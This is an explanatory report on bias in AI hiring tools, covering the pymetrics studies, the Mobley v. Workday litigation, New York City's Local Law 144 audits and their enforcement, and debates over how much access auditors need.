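Only 40.2% of applicants stated their race. Bommasani and colleagues expect that they therefore undercounted the people affected, because some positions had too few applicants known to be Black or Asian to test. They are right about the totals, but the percentages could be too high or too low. For instance, if successful Black applicants were less willing to state their race than unsuccessful ones, the gaps would look too large.

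The researchers treated "do not recommend" as a rejection. Recruiters could hardly have read every application, since each position received an average of 2,404, but the records don't include final hiring decisions. Bommasani and colleagues cite other research on smaller applicant pools, in which recruiters shortlisted people from the bottom half of a ranking 18–31% of the time. Some of pymetrics's clients divided applicants into three or five levels instead of two.

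The biggest gap is that nobody has shown from these records whether people who score well on the games do the job well. An employer that used pymetrics could defend its selections by proving that the games, unlike Duke Power's diploma requirement, measured ability to do the job. Without that evidence, adverse impact is only a reason to investigate, and we can't tell whether the people rejected everywhere would have made good employees.

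Much of the data also comes from outside the United States, and London was the applicants' most common city. The four-fifths rule is therefore often only a benchmark here, not the applicable law. Screeners that read résumés may behave differently from those that use games.

### Correcting a shared system

One advantage of a monoculture is that a vendor can correct a flaw for all its clients at once. Someone who wanted 156 separate human resources departments to stop favouring white applicants would have to persuade each of them, whereas a vendor could change a game or a training method and improve every model that uses it. The flaw is also easier to find because the vendor holds comparable records from every client. The pymetrics study, for example, would not have been possible if the 156 employers had kept separate paper files.

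The advantage exists only if the flaw is in a shared part. pymetrics used 555 models, trained on the staff of different employers, and adverse impact appeared in some positions but not others. If the cause is the choice of employees for a model to imitate, the vendor has to repair the models one by one. If the cause is a game that one group finds harder for irrelevant reasons, replacing it could help everywhere, but a mistake in the replacement would spread just as widely. Amsterdam's attempt to fix its welfare model ended up disadvantaging different groups, and it would have done far more damage if every Dutch city had used the same system.

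The vendor also has to know there is a problem. pymetrics looked for bias and published its results, but the pooled analysis gave it no reason to act.

More vendors would not necessarily solve the problem either. Bommasani and colleagues warn that models from different companies can reject the same people if the models share training data or are built on the same underlying model. They recommend that regulators measure how often models reject the same people, instead of assuming that each vendor gives people an independent chance.

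### One applicant's hundred rejections

The lawsuit *Mobley v. Workday* raises these questions about a much larger vendor. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies using its AI hiring tools and was rejected every time. Some rejections allegedly came within hours, and the plaintiffs argue that the mention of Morehouse College on his résumé could have signalled his race (Columbus' BIN 1230, *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, 2026). Workday denies wrongdoing and says that its tools assess qualifications and its customers decide whom to reject.

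A hundred rejections in a row are a good reason to examine the software, but they aren't enough to distinguish bias from ordinary competition. The plaintiffs cite testimony from a Workday witness that its recruiting software handled more than 356 million applications in 2024 and that employers made more than 27 million offers, or about one for every 13 applications. If each application independently had that chance of success, someone who sent 100 would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers, so about 37 of every 100,000 such applicants would get none. Some applicants have lower odds because of a competitive field or a poor match. If each of their applications had a 2% chance, they would be rejected all 100 times about 13% of the time.

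The speed of the rejections is better evidence of automation than of bias. An employer can set its own filter, such as a required licence, and reject people within minutes without using any AI. The court distinguishes software that only applies an employer's filter from software that takes part in the choice. In July 2024 it held that Workday could plausibly be liable as an agent of the employers, because its tools allegedly recommended some candidates and rejected others (Strydom, 2026, *The Workday Rulings So Far Point at the Employer's Own Settings*). A spreadsheet company would not be liable if an employer sorted applicants by date of birth and removed everyone over 40, since the spreadsheet plays no part in the choice.

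The judge, Rita Lin, rejected the claim that Workday intended to discriminate, so the case is about disparate impact. In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using that theory to enforce civil rights laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*, but this private lawsuit has continued. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* lists a July 2026 ruling that denied Workday an immediate appeal on whether applicants can bring disparate impact claims under federal age discrimination law.

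#### Whether the rejections belong together

In May 2025, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2025) preliminarily allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join Mobley's age claim. It found that Mobley had substantially alleged a "unified policy" of using Workday's AI to score and sort applicants. On this view, the software is the "glue" that was missing in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*.

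Workday had argued that its features could affect applicants differently at different employers. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) reports that the court did not think such differences defeated the claim if a unified policy had an overall disparate impact. The pymetrics results show why that overall figure is risky for either side to rely on. Older applicants might do badly in some jobs and well in others, so that the overall figure showed no disparity. They might also apply more often for selective jobs, which could produce an overall disparity even if no individual job had one.

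Three more named plaintiffs have since joined the case, and the claims now cover race, sex, age and disability. Maatman, Brown and Underwood (2026) explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 the court also let claims under California law go ahead, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its headquarters in the state. The court dismissed a new race claim by an Asian American plaintiff because she had not obtained permission to add it, so the dismissal does not indicate whether the software disadvantages Asian applicants.

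On September 14, 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to certify the case as a class action. Workday opposed this on November 10 and asked the court to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people had joined. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises its arguments:

- Two different companies built the three disputed features and trained them on different data, and each customer decides whether to switch them on and how to configure them. In effect, Workday denies that its customers form a monoculture.
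- For most of the 15,000 people, there is no evidence that the AI features ever scored them.
- The plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at the 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not.
- The plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data Workday had produced did not include it, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections.

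If people get the same response from employers that have switched the AI off, their rejections alone are weak evidence that the AI discriminates. But the similar responses are also poor evidence that the AI is harmless. People join a lawsuit like this because employers rejected them, so their accounts would consist mostly of rejections at both kinds of employer even if the AI doubled the rejection rate for older applicants. Their accounts leave out the older applicants who got jobs and all younger applicants.

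Workday also argues that the court would have to examine its role job by job. This would help Workday, because many individual jobs may have too few applicants for even a substantial gap to be statistically significant. pymetrics, by contrast, looked better when all its jobs were pooled.

A much better test would compare how older and younger applicants for similar jobs fared before and after employers enabled a feature, with employers that never enabled it as a control. This requires the age and outcome of every applicant. In May 2026 the court refused to make Workday hand over its customers' applicant data. In July it found that Workday did not possess the data in the legal sense, because the data sits in separate accounts that Workday's contracts prevent it from freely accessing. Strydom adds that Workday's own bias tests of one feature are also unavailable, because its lawyers prepared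 the data and used the results to give legal advice.

Judge Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027. They concern whether the applicants can sue as a group, so even a win for the plaintiffs would not decide whether Workday's software discriminates.

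## Legally required audits and the access auditors get

The applicants suing Workday could not obtain its customers' records even with a court's help. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use certain hiring tools to have an outside auditor calculate how different groups fare, and to publish the results. The city was the first government to require such audits of commercial software.

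### How a New York bias audit works

The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), which implements the law, bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" without a bias audit from the past year. The agency's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), explains the procedure.

1. The employer decides whether the law covers its tool. The tool must use machine learning, statistics or AI to assess people who have applied for a job or are up for promotion, and it must "substantially assist or replace" human judgment. That means the employer relies on the output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a person's conclusion. Software that only searches a bank of résumés or invites people to apply is exempt.

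2. An independent auditor takes on the work. The auditor can't work for the employer or the vendor, have helped to develop or distribute the tool, or have a financial interest in either company. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

3. The auditor collects data, normally from the tool's real use. Several employers can pool their data, even if they hire for different jobs. If there is too little, the auditor can use "test data", for which the city sets no requirements. The auditor may not infer anyone's race or sex.

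4. The auditor calculates each group's selection rate and impact ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. For tools that give scores, the selection rate is replaced by a scoring rate, the share of a group that scores above the median. The auditor can leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

5. The employer publishes a summary with the rates, the ratios, the source of the data and the number of people whose race or sex is unknown. It must also tell applicants about the tool at least 10 business days before using it.

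The law does not require employers to act on bad results. An employer could publish an impact ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking Local Law 144, although it might be breaking other discrimination laws.

### Why so few employers publish

For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students acted as job seekers and looked for the required documents from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Among the 267 employers with open jobs in New York, 14 had published an audit.

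Nobody can calculate a rate of lawbreaking from these figures. An employer with no visible audit might not use such a tool, might have decided the law doesn't cover it, or might have hidden the report deep in its website. Two employers using identical software could have different duties if one gives the score more weight. The researchers use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which outsiders can't tell whether a missing audit breaks the law. Of the 26 employers that answered their follow-up questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

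Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule. But in a companion study, auditors said that many, if not most, of the tools on the market fail that rule, and several had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. A low ratio can help someone sue the employer, while the fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 per violation per day.

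Suppose 100 employers each use one covered tool, and half of the tools have an impact ratio below 0.8. If 40% of the employers with good results publish them and only 2% of those with bad results do, the public sees 20 good audits and one bad one. The published audits therefore can't show how common bias is in New York's hiring tools.

### What the published audits contain

A larger collection of audits shows worse results. For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours finding 44 reports, published up to early November 2024, which contained 116 audits. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, alone or combined with sex.

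This could be consistent with only nine of 386 ratios being low, because one audit contains many ratios. If 2.3% of ratios were low and were spread randomly across audits, about 38% of audits with 20 ratios each would include at least one low ratio. Some low ratios will also occur by chance because some groups are small. For example, a group that makes up 2% of 1,000 applicants has only 20 members.

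Missing data is a bigger problem. In 83% of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was unknown, and several audits had more unknown applicants than known ones. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the lowest and highest selection rates a group could have if all the unknown applicants belonged to it:

$$\frac{\text{selected}}{\text{known} + \text{unknown}} \leq \text{selection rate} \leq \frac{\text{selected} + \text{unknown}}{\text{known} + \text{unknown}}$$

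For example, suppose a tool selects 100 of a group's 200 known applicants and 55% of the most selected group. The published ratio is 0.91. If another 100 applicants of unknown race all belonged to the first group, the true ratio could be anywhere from 0.61, if none of them were selected, to 1.21, if all of them were. By this method, 70% of the published ratios could be below 0.8. The assumption is extreme, since the unknown applicants won't all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%.

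About 16% of the reports used test data instead of data from real hiring. One of these audits used applicant scores from a random number generator, and in another, every group had exactly the same selection rate. Reports on HireVue tools from JetBlue, Pfizer and other employers appeared to share some underlying results. This is possible because employers can pool their data, but a reader couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report.

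The audits also differed in how they calculated impact ratios. The city's definition compares each group with the most selected one, so a ratio can't exceed 1, but 54% of the audits had at least one ratio above 1.

### The Comptroller's review

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, whose office checks how public bodies perform, called New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises the findings, which cover the law's first two years. The city agency that enforces the law had examined 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. The staff also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency.

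All 32 companies had published something, so this comparison doesn't cover employers that published no audit. The low number of complaints isn't reassuring either, because most callers could not get through and few applicants would know that software had scored them.

According to Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the agency accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said it saw no evidence of widespread violations, and declined to research why complaints were so rare or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. (Timko and Schmidt work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells Local Law 144 audits and so benefits if employers expect stricter enforcement.)

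The agency has since become more assertive. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, as well as more money, more staff and a new research and analytics division. Its priorities include algorithmic decisions and consumer issues such as hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel.

### What a good result leaves untested

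Even if an employer does everything right and all its ratios are above 0.8, the audit covers only race and sex, so it couldn't have helped with Mobley's claims about age and disability. It also doesn't examine whether the tool measures ability to do the job. If the employer pooled its data with other employers' data, a good overall ratio can hide large gaps in individual jobs.

For scoring tools, the median is also a poor proxy for a real hiring decision. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 of the men and 48 of the women score above the median, the women's impact ratio is 0.92. But if the employer uses the same scores to interview only the top 20 applicants, and 15 of them are men, the women's impact ratio for interviews is 0.33.

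Even a perfect ratio doesn't rule out direct discrimination, because it doesn't account for qualifications. A tool could penalise women and still have a ratio of 1 if the women who applied were better qualified than the men.

### Audits as hypothesis tests

The city allows test data when there isn't enough real data for a "statistically significant" audit, but doesn't define the phrase. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that this omission is more than technical. They treat an audit as a hypothesis test, in which a presumption stands unless the evidence against it is strong enough, so the choice of presumption determines who bears the burden of proof and what they must prove.

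Imagine a law, stricter than New York's, that requires an impact ratio of at least 0.8. Let $g$ be 0.8 minus the tool's true ratio, so that the tool complies if $g$ is zero or less. An auditor can start from either of two presumptions:

- Compliance: $g \leq 0$ unless the auditor can prove otherwise.
- Non-compliance: $g > 0$ unless the employer can prove otherwise.

Suppose the tool selects 60 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women. The women's ratio is 0.83, but with so few applicants the 95% interval runs from 0.65 to 1.07. That is too wide to reject either presumption, so the tool passes if the law presumes compliance and fails if it presumes non-compliance. At the same selection rates, the employer would need about 2,700 applicants of each sex to prove that its tool complied.

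The presumption also affects how much data an employer will want to hand over. If the law presumes compliance, a small dataset protects the employer because the auditor will struggle to prove a violation, but an employer presumed non-compliant needs a large dataset to clear itself. Cen and Alur warn that Local Law 144 can reward employers for supplying as little data as possible, because it doesn't specify a presumption or the period the data must cover.

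Asking for a significant result is also a problem because a test can produce significant evidence against a presumption but never in favour of it. If an auditor presumes that a tool is fair, and it is, collecting more data won't produce a significant result except by chance. A clearer rule would state the presumption, the smallest gap that matters and the acceptable risk of each kind of error.

### Queries, records and code

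An auditor's conclusions also depend on what the company lets the auditor see. With query access, often called black-box access, the auditor submits cases and sees only the answers, as in a paired test. Decision records show what happened to real people. Code and training data show how the company built the system and what the system was meant to predict.

The table compares what each can detect, using the three meanings of systemic discrimination.

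| Access | A pattern in one system | Inherited disadvantage | Repetition across organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Yes, for the features the auditor varies | Only with outside data on how those features differ between equally qualified groups | Yes, if the auditor can query each organisation's system |
| Decision records | Yes, as a gap in real outcomes | Yes, with a good measure of qualification that earlier discrimination hasn't distorted | Only if the records identify the same people at several organisations |
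| Code and training data | Explicit rules, but often not the size of the gap | Possible causes, such as a badly chosen target | Shared parts, but not who gets rejected repeatedly |

The earlier example of a résumé screener that lowers scores for employment gaps shows why a combination of kinds of access works best. An auditor who can query the screener can add a gap to a résumé and measure the penalty. Records show which groups have more gaps and, if they include job performance, whether gaps predict it. Code may show that the developers added the penalty deliberately, or training data may show that the model learned it from past decisions.

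Cen and Alur consider query access the minimum for a meaningful audit. The same training data can produce models that behave differently, so an auditor who inspects only the data can't be sure what the finished system does. With query access, an auditor can test the system itself, including in situations that haven't arisen yet, without requiring the company to reveal trade secrets. Cen and Alur compare this to crash-testing a car without taking it apart.

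Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that auditors who can only feed a system inputs and observe its outputs may miss rare failures, because there are too many inputs to try. A company that knows a test in advance can also prepare its system to pass it. With access to a model's internal workings, auditors can search for failures more efficiently, and with documents and training data they can trace a fault to its source.

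The disagreement is smaller than the titles suggest, because Cen and Alur also say that queries aren't always enough. One of their examples is Facebook's news feed, which around 2017 gave emotional reactions such as the angry face five times as much weight as a "like". Facebook's data scientists later found that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation. An outsider might have needed a great many queries to work out that weighting, but someone with access to the training objectives could have read it there.

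Cen and Alur doubt that calculating the ratios required by Local Law 144 takes more than query access and knowledge of who applies. That seems right for estimating a gap in outcomes, but auditors need more than this to find out why the gap exists or whether it affects people who could do the job.

### The outside audit of pymetrics

In 2020 pymetrics, a vendor of game-based hiring tests, gave a team from Northeastern University a level of access that few companies have given auditors. *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms* (Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) checked whether the company's software released only models that satisfied the four-fifths rule, as pymetrics had promised. The company tested each new model on a set of past players, typically more than 10,000, with equal numbers from each group.

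The team received the source code, internal manuals and working files behind seven client models, along with the full data for one of them. It confirmed that the code calculated the impact ratio correctly for two sexes and five racial or ethnic categories, and that the models didn't use race or sex as an input. The auditors then fed in distorted data about current employees, as a dishonest client might, and couldn't get a biased model past the checks.

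The auditors found that a pymetrics employee could upload a model without testing it, because the final system didn't repeat the test. To prevent this, the company relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, which the auditors considered reasonable.

Before starting, the auditors agreed not to question the choice of the four-fifths rule or test combinations of race and sex. They also didn't examine whether the games measured anything relevant to a job, or how pymetrics checked its models on real applicants after release.

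That last limit helps explain why the later study of pymetrics's records could find adverse impact in dozens of positions. For example, a model could select 50% of both Black and white players in the test set, then 45% of the Black and 60% of the white people who applied for a particular job. It would pass the company's check with a ratio of 1 but have a ratio of 0.75 in use. The audit and the later study can both be right because the audit examined a safeguard applied before release, while the study examined what happened afterwards.

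### Who pays the auditor

pymetrics paid for the audit, and four of the paper's eight authors worked there. The Northeastern team tried to limit the company's influence. The money went to the university as a grant, and all of it arrived before the auditors delivered their findings. They kept their tests secret, published the contract and had the final say over what they wrote, although pymetrics had 30 days to fix any problem before they could discuss it publicly. The company's employees contributed to the paper's background and discussion but, according to the paper, did not alter the audit's methods or results.

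These measures made it harder for pymetrics to buy a good result, but the company could still influence which questions the auditors asked, because both sides had agreed on the scope in advance. It also selected the sample models, five of them at random.

A commercial auditor has a stronger incentive to please the client, because it may want the client's business again next year. New York's rules forbid auditors to hold a financial interest in the employer or vendor, but the client still chooses and pays the auditor. Gerchick and colleagues mention the risk of "opinion shopping", in which a company tries several auditors until it finds a lenient one. One auditor in their collection of audits declared whether tools had "passed", and they found no published audit in which it failed a tool. The auditor may have been lenient, or clients may not have published the audits that their tools failed.

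Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and Cen and Alur note that a public board oversees them in the United States. A city could license AI auditors in a similar way, or assign them to employers and collect the fees itself. Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination* looked at early audits of hiring systems and the incentives behind them. It concluded that auditing won't produce accountability without specific standards and regulators to enforce them.

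### Whether an audit should question the system's goal

Critics object that narrow audits take the system's purpose for granted. The American health-care algorithm would have passed an audit of how accurately it predicted costs, although cost was the wrong thing to predict. The pymetrics auditors accepted that good employees could be identified by how they played games. In both cases, a choice outside the audit's scope could build inherited disadvantage into the system.

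Defenders of narrow audits can reply that the results are comparable and the rules enforceable. If every employer has to report the same ratio, a regulator can rank tools, track them over time and fine anyone who leaves out a figure. Fining a company for choosing a debatable goal is much harder, and two careful auditors might disagree about what the goal should be. The Comptroller's staff could identify 17 potential violations because the law contained specific requirements to check.

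New York's rules trade some depth for comparability, but the results are still not fully comparable. Employers can use different data and put their reports almost anywhere on their websites, and auditors calculate the ratio in different ways. Gerchick and colleagues recommend a central public archive, a standard format and clearer rules on missing data, none of which would require agreement about what a fair hiring tool should predict. A law could also make employers publish evidence that the tool predicts job performance. Others could then challenge what the tool is meant to predict without each auditor having to invent a standard.

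### The law in late 2026

The European Union's AI Act covers more uses than New York's law but doesn't require companies to publish impact ratios. It classifies software for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits as high-risk. Providers must assess whether such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it and again after any substantial change. They can often do this assessment themselves. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU has reportedly delayed them until December 2027.

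Since President Trump's order against disparate impact enforcement, US federal regulators have been less likely to act against an employer with a bad published ratio than they were in 2023. But the order can't repeal the employment discrimination statute, so applicants can still sue.

Several states have added their own rules. Cunningham and Witt (2026) report that since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required employers to give notice when they use it. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes "an increasingly complex compliance landscape" for employers in California. The state's civil rights rules that took effect in October 2025 explicitly apply discrimination law to automated hiring systems and require employers to keep the related records for four years. The rules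 don't require a bias audit, but a court can consider whether an employer tested its tool.

Colorado attempted a broader law with its 2024 AI Act, which required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess high-risk systems every year. In 2025, lawmakers were still arguing over the act's contents and postponed its start from February to June 2026.
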